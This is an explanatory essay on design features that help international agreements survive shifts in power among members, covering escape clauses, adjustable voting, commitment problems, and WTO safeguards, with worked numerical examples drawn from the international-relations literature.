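# Design features that let international agreements survive shifts in power among their members

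## Background on how international agreements are designed

An international agreement is a set of rules that two or more states negotiate and accept as binding. Some agreements also come with an organization that has a staff, a budget and a voting procedure. In *The Continent of International Law*, Koremenos put the number of agreements and later updates in force at close to 200,000. They cover subjects from nuclear weapons to human rights and the environment.

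A regime is the set of rules that states have agreed on to govern one subject, together with any organization that runs those rules. Political scientists often use the word more loosely. In the standard definition, from Krasner's *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (1982), regimes are the principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures "around which actor expectations converge", and many scholars include unwritten ones. Koremenos objects that almost anything could count as a regime under such a broad definition. The narrower definition suits a discussion of treaty design better because negotiators cannot set expiry dates for unwritten norms.

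Usually one powerful state or a small group of states, called the founder, has the most influence over a regime's original terms. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments that run short of foreign currency, is a clear example. Its members' votes depend on how much they pay in. *Rational Design* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) recounts that, at the Bretton Woods negotiations that created the IMF, the United States limited the largest permitted contribution to what Congress would authorize, and so made sure that no other state could have more control than it did.

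The founders of an international agreement do not remain its strongest members forever. A power shift is a lasting change in the relative capabilities of an agreement's members. It differs from a shock, such as a bad harvest or a sudden surge of imports, which passes and leaves the members about as strong as they were. Treaty writers have several ways to deal with changed circumstances, and how well these handle a power shift depends first on why members keep to the agreement.

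### Agreements without an enforcer

No higher authority can force states to keep their treaties. The nearest thing to a world court, the International Court of Justice in The Hague, cannot open a case on its own initiative, and it can hear a dispute only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction. Trade law has stronger enforcement, but the member states carry it out. When a panel of the World Trade Organization (WTO) finds that a state has broken the rules, the injured state itself retaliates, within limits that the organization authorizes, as Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal explain in *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001).

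Keohane (1982), in *The Demand for International Regimes*, compared regimes to contracts and warned against seeing them as weak governments. The parties have long-term aims and want to know what to expect of one another. They often bend or renegotiate the rules, enforcement is rarely automatic, and any state can refuse to join or leave later. The side with better alternatives has more power because it needs the agreement less and can hold out for better terms, so a voluntary bargain may still be very unequal.

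An agreement lasts only while its members prefer staying to leaving and prefer following its rules to cheating. Rules that meet this condition are called "incentive compatible". Koremenos and colleagues accept, however, that a state can lose on particular decisions or occasionally break a rule without the institution falling apart. Over the long run, states must gain from taking part or they will abandon it. Likewise, if members must apply sanctions themselves, the threat is credible only when they have their own reasons to carry it out.

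Recent American policy suggests how little may stop a state from leaving agreements it no longer sees as beneficial. *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), a presidential memorandum of January 7 published in the Federal Register, ordered departments to withdraw the country from 35 bodies outside the United Nations and 31 within it, on the ground that membership was contrary to US interests. In late September the government also gave notice that it would leave the Council of Europe's anti-corruption group, which only Russia and Belarus had left before (ABC News, *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel*, 2026). These are not cases of a power shift, because the memorandum rests on a judgment about interests rather than a loss of capability. But a state that has just lost or gained a lead in power can withdraw in the same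 way.

### The rational design project

Through the 1990s, scholars of international institutions disagreed most sharply about whether institutions matter at all. Koremenos and two colleagues asked instead why institutions differ so much from one another. For example, every state has one vote in the UN General Assembly, while large economies have many more votes than small ones in the IMF. Agreements on trade in a commodity typically expire after a few years, but the Antarctic Treaty has no end date. In a special issue of the journal *International Organization* that they edited, the three set out a framework for explaining these differences. Eight studies applied it to subjects from airline regulation to prisoners of war, and a closing article tallied the results.

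The project's central assumption is that self-interested states deliberately choose an institution's features to solve particular problems they share. This conflicts with the realist view that institutions are little more than a mask for state power, and with constructivism where it treats institutions as independent forces that spread norms. The assumption still leaves room for governments to misread their circumstances and make mistakes. States can also choose a design by choosing an existing forum. The countries that generate most of the world's patents, for example, moved intellectual property from the UN agency for that subject to the WTO because the WTO offered better enforcement.

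The framework also assumes that future gains matter enough to states to make cooperation possible, that negotiating and running an institution takes resources, and that states dislike risk. Most of its claims about flexibility depend on the last assumption. The framework has rivals. Voeten's review *Making Sense of the Design of International Institutions* (2019) discusses theories that treat institutions as bargains alongside theories that treat design as a process over time, and Duffield's *The Limits of "Rational Design"* criticizes the project.

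The framework sorts design choices along five dimensions. Membership concerns who may belong. The G7 admits only rich countries, while the UN admits almost any state. Scope is the range of issues the rules cover. Centralization is how far a single body carries out important tasks, which may be as modest as collecting statistics and need not include any power to punish. Control is the way members make collective decisions, especially their voting rules. Flexibility is how far the arrangement can adapt to new circumstances.

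On this account, these choices depend on the kind of problem the members face. An enforcement problem exists when members have strong incentives to cheat. A distribution problem exists when several deals would work but the members disagree over which to adopt, because each divides the gains differently. Uncertainty about the state of the world means that governments do not know the consequences of their actions or of the agreement itself. The last two are easy to confuse. Canada and the United States face a distribution problem without uncertainty when they divide a known catch of salmon. Japan and the United States face uncertainty when they jointly research a missile defense, because they know that both will share the findings but not whether any will be worth having. The choices also depend on how many states are involved and how unequal they are.

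### Two kinds of flexibility

An escape clause lets a member suspend an obligation temporarily, on stated conditions, without leaving the agreement. For example, if a few producers suddenly flood a country with steel, trade rules allow its government to protect the domestic industry for a while, but all its other obligations, and those of other members, still stand. Koremenos and colleagues call this adaptive flexibility, which means handling special cases without changing the rules.

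Transformative flexibility is a built-in way to change the rules themselves. Commodity agreements, for example, typically have initial terms of five to seven years, after which they expire and members must negotiate again if they still want an agreement. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade had no expiry date, but it also allowed for change through periodic rounds of negotiation, which eventually led to its successor, the WTO.

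Unlike a surge of steel imports, a power shift such as the loss of a lead in steelmaking may be permanent. A government that has lost its lead will want different rules more than a temporary exemption from the old ones.

### The conjectures that bear on power

The project drew sixteen propositions from these materials, linking problems to design features. The authors call them conjectures because they rest on common reasoning about rational choice, supported by published models, but were not themselves formally derived. Each describes the effect of one factor, all else equal. The conjectures need not be consistent with one another, and some are not. The labels below are the authors' own.

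Flexibility increases with uncertainty about the state of the world (F1). A risk-averse government will hesitate to commit to terms that may turn out badly, but is more likely to sign if it can adjust them later. For its first thirty years, the Antarctic Treaty could be changed only by unanimous consent. After that, individual states could press for renegotiation under majority rule. This cautious arrangement gave members time to learn what burdens the treaty imposed and who gained from it.

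Flexibility also increases with the severity of the distribution problem (F2). States that expect to live with an agreement for decades have more at stake in who gets the better terms, so they bargain harder and may fail to agree. If the term is shorter or a renegotiation is planned, a state loses less by accepting worse terms the first time.

Flexibility decreases with the number of members (F3). Reopening a treaty takes time and money, and it lets any member block the whole bargain to demand a larger share. Commodity agreements with forty or so members are therefore renegotiated much less often than monetary agreements among the G7. Large groups may instead use devices that do not require every member to renegotiate, such as an escape clause with a central monitor to prevent abuse, or a standing body that can adjust the terms. Withdrawal clauses, which let a member leave the agreement,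 probably depend little on the number of members. A founder that wants wide participation faces a difficulty under F3, because each state it brings in makes later adjustment harder.

Three conjectures concern members' control over an institution. The first is that each member has less control as the number of members grows (V1). The other two bear more closely on power. The second is that members who contribute more get more control (V2), because a state whose money or cooperation is vital to the institution will demand more say, and the others will grant it to keep that state in. The permanent members of the UN Security Council got their vetoes for this reason, since the Council could hardly enforce its resolutions without their military and financial support. The third is that uncertainty about the state of the world increases the demand for vetoes, or for supermajority rules that let a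 group of states block a decision (V3), because states want protection against decisions they can't foresee when they sign.

Together, V2 and V3 suggest how a founder can keep the most votes even after other members begin to contribute more. V2 explains why the founder has the most votes on the first day, when it contributes the most, but it doesn't oblige the founder to give up votes once others contribute more. The founder may also be able to use the veto it obtained as insurance (V3) to stop others from taking those votes.

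Koremenos and colleagues acknowledge that enforcement and distribution problems call for conflicting membership rules. Where enforcement is hard, members should restrict entry (M1), because temptations to free-ride grow with numbers, and when one state in a group of three cheats, the other two may have to suspend their own cooperation to punish it. Where distribution is hard, they should widen entry (M3), because more members mean more possible trades, and a state that does poorly against one partner can make up for it against another. An agreement that faces both problems cannot both restrict and widen entry. Koremenos and colleagues suggest using membership rules to deal with enforcement and handling distribution through scope, by adding issues on which the disappointed states can gain.

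In the closing article, Koremenos and colleagues classified nearly 70 percent of the findings on the conjectures as strongly positive and about 11 percent as strongly negative. All five studies that examined F1 supported it, as did three of the four on F2 and the only one on F3. M1 failed in all three studies that addressed it. One reason is that restricting membership can exclude the state whose behavior an agreement is meant to change, such as the upstream polluter of a river. V2, the conjecture most closely related to power, received qualified support from a single case. These figures are more a first check than a test, since the contributors concentrated on the conjectures most relevant to their own cases. Koremenos and colleagues also concede that they left power underdeveloped because they found no compelling formal results to build on.

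International institutions change slowly. Japan and Germany have modest roles in the UN because they have never managed to reverse the 1944–45 decision that denied them permanent seats on the Security Council. Rising powers generally have less influence in old institutions than they would in new ones, and former powers have more. States that benefit from the existing terms resist change, renegotiation takes time and effort, and cautious governments are reluctant to risk untried rules. Institutions need some of this stability, because rules that changed with every shift in the balance of power would not solve members' problems. But pressure for change builds while the rules stay the same, and the only firm limit on that pressure is that states can leave.

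In later work, Koremenos divided flexibility into separate tools and argued that they are not substitutes, because each addresses a different problem. The tools also differ in what they change and who can trigger them.

| Feature | What it changes | Who can trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| Escape clause | One member's obligation, for a time | The member in difficulty, on the conditions in the treaty |
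| Expiry date | The whole agreement, which ends unless members renew it | Nobody needs to: the date arrives, and those who want the agreement must act to keep it |
| Review clause | Nothing by itself; members re-examine the terms while these stay in force | The date or event named in the treaty, though any change still needs the members' consent |
| Votes or seats that follow capability or contribution | Who controls decisions | A change in the measured contribution, if the formula is automatic; otherwise the members, by agreement |
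| Rules for joining | Who belongs and shares the costs and benefits | An applicant that meets the terms existing members have set |
| Withdrawal clause | One state's membership | Any member alone, usually after a period of notice |

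## Why a change in relative power can break an agreement that still benefits everyone

An agreement can collapse even though all its members would be better off keeping it in some form. Each member compares its share with what it could get outside the agreement. A power shift changes that alternative, but a treaty with fixed terms leaves the member's share unchanged.

### An example with two states

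Suppose a founder and one partner produce 100 a year by cooperating, measured in money or anything else that both states value and can divide. Without the agreement, the founder would get 55 a year and the partner 15. These are their outside options, or what each would get alone or in a rival arrangement. They add up to 70, so cooperation produces a surplus of 30. The two states split the surplus equally, so the treaty gives the founder 70 and the partner 30.

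Some years later the partner has caught up, and either state could get 35 a year alone. The outside options still add up to 70, and the surplus is still 30. But the partner receives only 30 under the treaty, so it leaves and gains 5 a year. The founder drops from 70 to 35, and together the two states lose 30 a year.

Some other splits would have survived the shift. Before it, the partner would have accepted any share of at least 15, and the founder would have given up at most 45, since it could get 55 alone. After it, both would have accepted any share for the partner from 35 to 65. Shares from 35 to 45 were therefore acceptable to both sides throughout. For example, a treaty that gave the partner 40 from the start would have survived, although the founder would have received 60 instead of 70 while it was strong.

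### How large a shift fixed terms can survive

The table shows the same exercise for shifts of different sizes. The first column is the amount by which the partner's outside option rises and the founder's falls.

| Size of the shift | Outside options afterwards (founder, partner) | Shares for the partner that both accept afterwards | Fixed shares for the partner that hold before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
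| 0 | 55, 15 | 15 to 45 | 15 to 45 |
| 10 | 45, 25 | 25 to 55 | 25 to 45 |
| 20 | 35, 35 | 35 to 65 | 35 to 45 |
| 30 | 25, 45 | 45 to 75 | 45 only |
| 40 | 15, 55 | 55 to 85 | None |

In general, some fixed split survives if and only if the shift in outside options is no larger than the surplus. If the total is T, the founder's original outside option is A, the partner's is B, and the shift is d, then both states at first accept any share for the partner from B to T − A. After the shift, they accept any share from B + d to T − A + d. These ranges overlap only if B + d is no more than T − A, which means that d is no more than the surplus, T − A − B. If power moves back and forth several times, or the outside options change by unequal amounts, but the total stays the same, some fixed split survives if and only if the best outside options the two states will ever have add up to no more than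 the total. In the example they add up to 55 + 35 = 90, which is within the total of 100.

The rule establishes only that a lasting split exists, and the states may well not choose it. An equal division of the surplus seems natural, but it fails once the shift exceeds 15. To survive a shift of 30, the founder would have to give its partner 45 from the first day and keep 55, no more than it could get alone. Adjustable terms are therefore useful to a founder even when the shift is smaller than the surplus, because they spare it from making concessions in advance for a change that may never come. When the shift is larger than the surplus, the agreement cannot last without them.

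The example leaves out cheating. A state can stay in an agreement and secretly break it, so it may need more than its outside option to comply. If each state needed 5 more, the only fixed share for the partner that would survive the shift of 20 is 40. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, finds that lopsided deals between equally powerful states are harder to enforce than even ones, because the state with the worse share is more tempted to renege. A weak state will accept a lopsided deal because going without one would hurt it more. As it gets stronger, this stops being true, and it may begin to cheat well before it has a reason to leave.

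The example also assumes that both states know each other's outside options. Real governments conceal and exaggerate theirs, so a founder may not be able to tell whether a partner is ready to leave or is bluffing. When there are more than two states, the remaining members may carry on without the one that leaves, which weakens its threat. But several members may do better by leaving together than any of them would alone, so an agreement can fail even when each member's share is worth more than its individual outside option.

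### Why the members may not renegotiate in time

The founder and its partner could avoid the break by moving to an equal split, which would leave each 15 better off than alone. But any other split that gives the partner between 35 and 65 would also be better for both than ending the agreement, and they disagree about which to choose.

In Fearon's account, states that try to cooperate must first bargain over which deal to adopt and then enforce it. Earlier theorists had concentrated on enforcement and concluded that a long future helps, because a state that expects to deal with the others for decades has more to lose from their retaliation if it cheats. Fearon agrees, but argues that a long future also makes bargaining harder. A better share is worth more the longer it will last, so states hold out longer to get it.

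In Fearon's model there are two possible deals, each state prefers a different one, and both go without cooperation until one concedes. If getting its preferred deal is worth 20 percent more to a state than conceding, and states value a benefit 10 percent less for each year they wait for it, the average delay is one year, and they settle within a year about 63 percent of the time. The average delay is inversely proportional to this discount rate, so it is two years at 5 percent and ten years at 1 percent. These figures come from the slowest of the model's equilibria, and in others one side concedes sooner.

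By the same logic, states settle faster when the gains from cooperating will last only a short time. Koremenos and colleagues also use this reasoning to conjecture that agreements are more flexible when the distribution problem is more severe.

How far the result applies to real negotiations is uncertain. In the standard models, states agree at once if they can propose any split and know each other's positions. If they do not know each other's positions, the models allow both quick agreement and long delay. In a larger group, a state that holds out also risks being left behind by the others. France and Germany used this threat against Britain during negotiations over the Single European Act.

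Fearon's historical cases suggest that such standoffs happen. In 1955 the US Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, argued against giving up American bargaining power in arms control for little in return, because the Soviet economy could not keep up with American military output indefinitely. In the Uruguay Round of trade talks, the United States and the European Community repeatedly let the deadline for US negotiating authority pass while each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies. Fearon does not claim to have tested the effect of a longer horizon, since governments' discount rates are very hard to measure.

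As Fearon notes, a power shift brings the bargaining problem back because it leads members to seek new terms. It probably also gives both sides a reason to stall. A partner that is still rising can expect a better offer next year. The founder has little reason to hurry either, since under a treaty with no end date it keeps collecting 70 as long as the talks last and the partner stays.

### The commitment problem

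A founder may also see a shift in power coming and act before it happens. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), and Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), explain why it might do so even if both states know everything relevant about each other.

1. Two states divide a stream of benefits year after year, and no authority above them can hold either to a promise about later years.
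2. Each state can use its power now to secure a lasting share, for instance by going to war, but doing so destroys part of the benefits.
3. One state is rising, so it will be able to secure more later than it could today.
4. To stop the declining state from acting now, the rising state must offer it at least as much as it could secure by acting.
5. Part of this offer consists of promises about later years, and the rising state will do better by breaking them once it is stronger.
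6. The declining state foresees this. If the part of the offer that it can believe is worth less than acting now, it acts, even though both states would have preferred a lasting bargain.

A declining state can break an agreement because it fears the peace it will have to accept after its rival has grown stronger. As Fearon points out, it need not expect an attack. Nor does either state have to be greedy or mistaken about the other's aims.

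Suppose two states are dividing 100 a year, and a war would permanently destroy a tenth of it and give the winner the remaining 90. The declining state has a 70 percent chance of winning today, so it can expect an average of 63 a year from fighting now. Next year its chance will fall to 40 percent and stay there. The rising state could then expect 54 a year from a war and would accept no less in a bargain, which leaves at most 46 for the declining state. Even if the rising state gave up the whole 100 this year to avoid a war, the declining state's total by the fourth year would be lower than what it could expect from fighting now. If its chance of winning fell only to 60 percent, it could keep up to 64 a year and would have no reason to fight.

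Powell states the general condition as an inequality. Let M₁ and M₂ be the value, counting all future years, of what the rising and declining states could secure by using their power at a given time. Let B be the value of everything there is to divide, and δ the weight that states put on next year relative to this one. Bargaining breaks down if

δM₁(next year) − M₁(now) > B − [M₁(now) + M₂(now)].

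Whether the agreement breaks depends on how the shift in power over one year compares with the surplus from not fighting. The speed of the shift therefore matters as well as its size. If the shift is slow, the declining state can collect a large share for many years before its position weakens, which may make waiting worthwhile.

Powell's condition resembles the fixed-split condition, since both compare a shift with a surplus, but the remedies differ. A fixed split fails because the terms cannot adjust when power shifts, so letting them change can save the agreement. In Powell's model the terms already change every year, and the declining state acts early because it expects them to become less favorable to it. A clause that adjusts the terms therefore solves the fixed-split problem but may worsen Powell's, unless it also limits how far or how fast the terms can change. That limit holds only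 while the rising state prefers staying in the agreement to leaving.

Tingley finds that when one side's bargaining strength is going to fall, a higher chance of continued interaction makes war more likely, because the weakening side has more years to worry about.

Members of a trade or environmental treaty will rarely go to war over its terms, but Powell's condition covers any inefficient way of securing a share. The condition also fits a model in which politicians who expect to lose office insulate a policy from their opponents, even though this makes the policy less efficient. A treaty's founder could similarly write rigid rules while it still can, or withhold help that would let its partner catch up. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to rivalry over advanced AI and argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive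 war.

The historical evidence for this mechanism is mixed. In 1914 German leaders feared Russia's growing military power, and they could not have relied on a Russian promise to stay out of the Balkans once Russia was stronger. But German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia. Fearon concludes that fear of decline made them more willing to risk war but did not cause the war by itself.

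Fearon also mentions a remedy, which is for a rising state to give up some of the sources of its new strength, as European powers sometimes did when they won territory and allowed rivals compensating gains. Concessions can also add to a rival's power, as Finland feared in 1939 when Stalin demanded islands near Leningrad. Powell finds that bargaining can survive a series of small changes of this kind, but a single large one can lead to war. This is some reason to prefer terms that change gradually.

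### What a founder can do about its own decline

One answer is lock-in, in which a strong state writes rules meant to keep favoring it after it weakens. In *After Victory*, Ikenberry (2000) studies the settlements that followed major wars and argues that a newly dominant state can dominate the others, abandon them, or turn its temporary advantage into an order they accept. To win their acceptance, it has to calm their fear of being dominated or abandoned by binding itself to the same institutions that bind them. It gives up some freedom to use its power now in exchange for rules that may outlast that power. Ikenberry thinks this works best when the gap in power is very wide, and among democracies, whose commitments are harder to undo.

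Such institutions "limit the returns to power", in Ikenberry's phrase, much as a constitution limits what a party can do after winning one election. The founding state loses from these limits at first but benefits once another state becomes more powerful.

Realists expect much less from the rules. According to Ikenberry's summary of *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), Gilpin holds that an international order reflects the distribution of power at the time. As that distribution changes, conflict builds until a major war decides who will write the next set of rules. Mearsheimer reaches a similar expectation from balance-of-power theory, in which states ally against the greatest threat. On this view, Western institutions such as NATO should have weakened and old rivalries returned once the Soviet threat was gone. Schweller, in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praises Ikenberry's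 book as a first step but doubts that institutions can bind great powers as it describes.

Ikenberry counts NATO's survival through the 1990s as evidence against the realists. It is weaker evidence that lock-in protects a declining founder, because power had shifted in the founder's favor. The end of the Cold War left the United States further ahead of its nearest rival than any leading state had been for three centuries. The rise of China is a closer test, and Ikenberry (2019) revisits his argument in light of it in *Reflections on After Victory*.

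Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) gives a different reason why regimes might last. Regimes provide information about what members are doing, make reputations matter, and link issues so that states can trade concessions across them. Members still want these services after the dominant state has declined, and keeping an existing regime is usually easier than building another. Keohane's argument requires the regime to remain useful, but it does not require the founder to have bound anyone. Fearon objects that Keohane concentrates on monitoring and enforcement and says too little about how members bargain over the terms.

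These views imply different numbers in the two-state example. If Ikenberry is right, institutions reduce what a member can get by leaving. If they lower the partner's outside option after the shift by 10 a year, from 35 to 25, the partner stays for its original 30. If Keohane is right, the regime adds to what the members produce together. With a total of 110 and the original outside options, the surplus is 40, and some fixed split can survive a shift of 40. Gilpin's view implies that shifts will sooner or later be too large for either effect to contain. Each view could be true of different agreements, which is why the size of the shift relative to the surplus matters more than whether institutions are binding in general. Kruck and Zangl, in *The Adjustment of International Institutions to Global Power Shifts* (2020), point out that declining powers, as well as rising ones, challenge existing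 terms.

### Why a founder might accept a clause that will cost it later

Suppose the original treaty had given the founder 70 a year but provided for an equal split once the partner caught up. The founder would get 20 a year less when the clause took effect, but the partner would not have kept accepting 30. Without the clause or a successful renegotiation, the treaty would break down and the founder would get 35 a year, 15 less than under the clause. If the two states would have renegotiated to an equal split anyway, the founder loses nothing by agreeing to it in advance and avoids the standoff.

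An adjustment clause can also bring the partner in sooner. Ikenberry notes that weaker states which expect the leading state to decline may prefer to wait for a better deal. Suppose the shift will come in five years and the treaty would be too hard to leave. If the partner joins on fixed terms, it gets 30 a year permanently. If it waits, it gets 15 a year for five years and can then negotiate an equal split. It loses 75 by waiting, but the equal split gives it 20 a year more than the fixed terms, so it recovers the loss in less than four years. A patient partner will therefore stay out, and the founder will get 55 a year until the shift. With the clause, the partner has no reason to wait, and the founder gets 70 a year from the start. The harder a treaty is to leave, the more a founder may need such a clause to persuade others to join.

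For the reason Fearon gives, such a clause should also shorten the first negotiation.

None of this will persuade a founder to accept an adjustment clause if it expects to stay ahead, or if it trusts its veto to preserve the old terms without driving anyone out. A founder that is sure it will decline soon may be no easier to persuade, since it might prefer acting early to a promise of half. The best time to agree on the clause is probably when the founder is strong but unsure how long its lead will last, because a cautious government may then accept a smaller share in some futures to protect itself against losing the agreement altogether.

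## Escape clauses that suspend an obligation for a time

Almost all trade agreements contain some form of escape clause. A state that uses one remains a member and resumes the suspended obligation later. In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, Rosendorff and Milner (2001) set out to explain why these clauses are so common.

Other legal devices can free a state from an obligation. A withdrawal clause lets a state end its membership and all the obligations that come with it. A reservation lets a state exclude or change a provision for itself when it joins, even without an emergency. A standing exception permanently exempts certain kinds of measure. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), for example, members may restrict trade at any time to protect public morals or human health, as long as the restriction is not disguised protectionism. Other members can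 challenge such a claim. *Talk the Talk and Walk the Walk* (Zhou 2026) describes a WTO panel ruling of January 30, 2026, that rejected an American attempt to justify parts of the Inflation Reduction Act on grounds of public morals. A state that stops complying without a legal ground is in breach.

### How much an escape should cost

In Rosendorff and Milner's model, two governments have agreed to keep their tariffs low. Each cares about its consumers, its tariff revenue and the profits of its own firms. The weight it gives to the firms varies from year to year, because a sudden fall in import prices, a new technology or a change in campaign finance rules can make their lobbying more effective. Each government knows how much pressure it faces this year but not how much the other faces, and neither can predict the pressure in later years.

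Each government would gain by protecting its own firms while the other kept its market open, but both lose if both do it. They can try to prevent this by threatening to end cooperation for good after any cheating. The threat works in every year only if

largest gain from cheating < δ/(1 − δ) × (yearly value of cooperating − yearly value without an agreement),

where δ is again the weight that states put on next year relative to this one. If a bad enough year can violate this condition, sooner or later one will. The agreement then ends, even though both governments would have preferred to resume it afterwards.

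An escape clause lets a government protect its firms for a year if it openly pays a penalty and then returns to low tariffs. The government will use the clause when the gain from protection is larger than the penalty and comply when it is smaller. But if the penalty is too high, a government under severe pressure would rather break the agreement and lose all future cooperation than pay. The less a government cares about the future, the lower the penalty has to be to prevent this.

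Suppose a government would gain 5 from protecting its firms in six years out of ten, 20 in three years and 60 in one. The other country always loses 25 from this protection. Without an agreement, both governments would protect their firms every year, so each would gain 15 on average and lose 25, a net loss of 10. If next year counts for 80 percent as much as this one, avoiding that loss in all future years is worth 40. That is enough to prevent cheating after a small or medium shock (when protection would gain 5 or 20) but not after a large one (when it would gain 60). The table shows what happens when the governments add an escape clause with different penalties. Its last column gives the agreement's value over all years, compared with having no agreement.

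| Penalty | Small shock (gain of 5) | Medium shock (gain of 20) | Large shock (gain of 60) | Value of the agreement to each state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Complies | Uses the clause | Uses the clause | 40 |
| 25 | Complies | Complies | Uses the clause | 55 |
| 50 | Complies | Complies | Leaves | 38 |

At a penalty of 10, each government uses the clause in four years out of ten, and in three of those four it gains 20 while its partner loses 25. At a penalty of 50, neither government uses the clause, and the agreement ends the first time either country has a large shock, which takes a little over five years on average. The ceiling in this example is about 39. A penalty of 25 does best because it deters the wasteful escapes and still permits the one in which the user gains more than its partner loses.

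A government pays the penalty without an outside authority to collect it, because its partner would otherwise treat the suspension as cheating and end cooperation. This works only if the partner knows about the payment, so the institution's job is to check that a state using the clause has paid and to tell the others.

Rosendorff and Milner add an earlier stage in which the governments negotiate the penalty, but they solve it only for identical countries. They expect unequal countries to disagree, with those that absorb shocks easily wanting a high penalty and those whose governments give in easily to special interests wanting a low one. A confident founder may therefore set a penalty that is too high for its own later needs.

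An escape clause should also make the initial agreement easier to reach. In Fearon's model, the fear of being stuck with poor terms prolongs bargaining, and a government that can suspend an obligation has less to fear. It has even less reason to fight over the terms if it cannot tell whom future shocks will hurt.

*Endogenous Politics and the Design of Trade Institutions* challenges the model's assumption that political pressure on governments is independent of the escape clause. If firms lobby harder when they know that protection is available, a clause that is easy to invoke creates some of the pressure it is meant to relieve.

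### Safeguards in trade law

Article XIX of the GATT is the classic escape clause. Under the WTO's published text, a member may suspend a tariff concession if unforeseen developments and its GATT obligations together increase imports so much that they cause or threaten serious injury to domestic producers. The suspension may go only as far and last only as long as the injury requires. The member must normally give notice and consult the exporting countries first. If they cannot agree, the member may still suspend the concession, and the exporters may then retaliate by suspending concessions of roughly equal value, which corresponds to the penalty in the model.

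Rosendorff and Milner argue that the escape clause in Article XIX was too burdensome to use. Governments invoked it only 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They much preferred antidumping duties, which they used more than 2,000 times after 1970. Governments can impose these duties on goods that foreign firms sell at less than "fair value", and they owe no compensation for doing so. They also pressed exporters into "voluntary" restraints, under which the exporter limited its own sales and kept the benefit of the higher price. Hansen and Prusa explain the American figures differently, arguing that firms filed antidumping complaints because they were more likely to win them. Rosendorff and Milner reply that governments rejected escape clause petitions because granting them was burdensome.

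The WTO's *Agreement on Safeguards*, a product of the Uruguay Round, made escape cheaper at first but added conditions:

- **Proof.** The government must hold a public investigation and show with objective evidence that imports are causing or threatening serious injury.
- **Duration.** Protection may last four years, or eight in total if it is still necessary and the industry is adjusting. If it lasts more than a year, the government must relax it at regular intervals.
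- **Reuse.** The government must then leave the same product unprotected for as long as the measure lasted, and for at least two years. Shorter waits apply to very brief measures and to developing countries.
- **Compensation.** The government should try to compensate exporters. If talks fail they may retaliate, but not in the first three years if imports have risen in absolute terms and the measure follows the rules.
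- **Monitoring.** A committee receives notice of each measure and, if an affected member asks, determines whether the government followed the required procedure.

The agreement also bans voluntary export restraints, so governments could no longer use them to avoid the official clause.

Governments know their own political troubles better than their partners do, and they have reason to exaggerate them. The waiting period reduces the incentive to invent an emergency, because a government that uses up its protection now will have to go without it later. Bagwell and Staiger (2005), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, analyze agreements in which governments have this private knowledge and find that limits on immediate reuse can leave governments better off.

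An escape clause can also be too hard to use. Europe's Exchange Rate Mechanism required governments to keep their currencies within agreed bands. Rosendorff and Milner recount that it allowed realignments less and less readily as monetary union approached, and that Britain and Italy left in 1992.

Countries often use safeguards today. On October 26, a WTO committee reviewed safeguard actions covering 39 products, 11 of them steel or other metals, and members noted the increase (WTO 2026). The GATT also has a separate escape clause for countries with balance-of-payments difficulties. The WTO reviewed a 10 percent American import surcharge under that clause, and the consultations closed after the United States ended the surcharge on July 24 (WTO 2026).

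### Whether states that can escape promise more

If Rosendorff and Milner are right, a government that can temporarily suspend an obligation should be willing to commit itself further. Kucik and Reinhardt (2008), in *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?*, tested this with antidumping, the form of flexibility that WTO members use most. Governments opened more than 2,900 antidumping investigations from 1995 to 2006, about nine times as many as countervailing-duty and safeguard investigations. A country can use antidumping only if it has a domestic mechanism for it, so Kucik and Reinhardt could compare countries with and without one.

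Simply comparing countries with and without antidumping laws would mislead, because a government that already plans to open its markets may adopt such a law in preparation, and the law would then go along with low tariffs without causing them. Kucik and Reinhardt also find that joining the WTO makes a state more likely to adopt such a law. They therefore model the choice to adopt the law as well as its possible effects. After this correction, countries with an antidumping mechanism were significantly more likely to join the WTO, accepted tighter legal limits on their tariffs and charged lower tariffs in practice.

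This is good evidence that flexibility attracts members. It is weaker evidence for the kind of clause that Rosendorff and Milner recommend, which penalizes the state that uses it, because antidumping carries little penalty. Lower tariffs may also make a country look more open than it has become. Kucik (2010), in *The Political Economy of Designing International Trade Institutions*, reports the critics' view that flexibility is another form of protection, and that some apparent concessions only replace tariffs with less visible barriers.

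Kucik studied 330 trade agreements since 1960 and found that a country's mix of industries strongly predicts how flexible its agreements are. Firms that compete with imports want escape clauses, while exporters are hurt by retaliation and prefer rigid rules. Kucik argues that a country with a larger market is better able to get the rules its producers want. In 1998 Turkey made a trade agreement with Slovakia that restricted all the common forms of escape, and another with Hungary that restricted only two. Hungary faced about three times as much net import competition from Turkey as Slovakia did, and Hungary's economy was more than twice the size of Slovakia's. Two agreements are weak evidence, but they suggest that an escape clause, like a voting rule, can reflect the balance of power when the parties signed.

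### When a state judges its own need

A government can always claim an emergency that it does not have. Pelc (2016), in *A Brief Intellectual History of Flexibility in Law*, traces how lawmakers have dealt with this in religious rules, human rights treaties and trade. When states abuse a loosely worded exception, informal norms against using it develop, and formal reform often follows. In the nineteenth century European leaders, Bismarck among them, broke treaties at will by claiming that circumstances had changed, which almost any power shift would have allowed them to do. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties accepts this ground only for a fundamental change that the parties did not foresee and that radically transforms their remaining obligations.

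Pelc finds in *Making and bending international rules* that drafters in very different fields have reached similar ways to limit abuse. The safeguards agreement relies on proof, time limits, compensation and outside monitoring. Article XXI of the GATT, the national security exception, has none of these in its text. A member may take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" if the action concerns nuclear materials or military supplies, or is taken during a war or "other emergency in international relations". Formally this is a standing exception, but a government can use it as an escape clause with no end date and no duty to compensate anyone.

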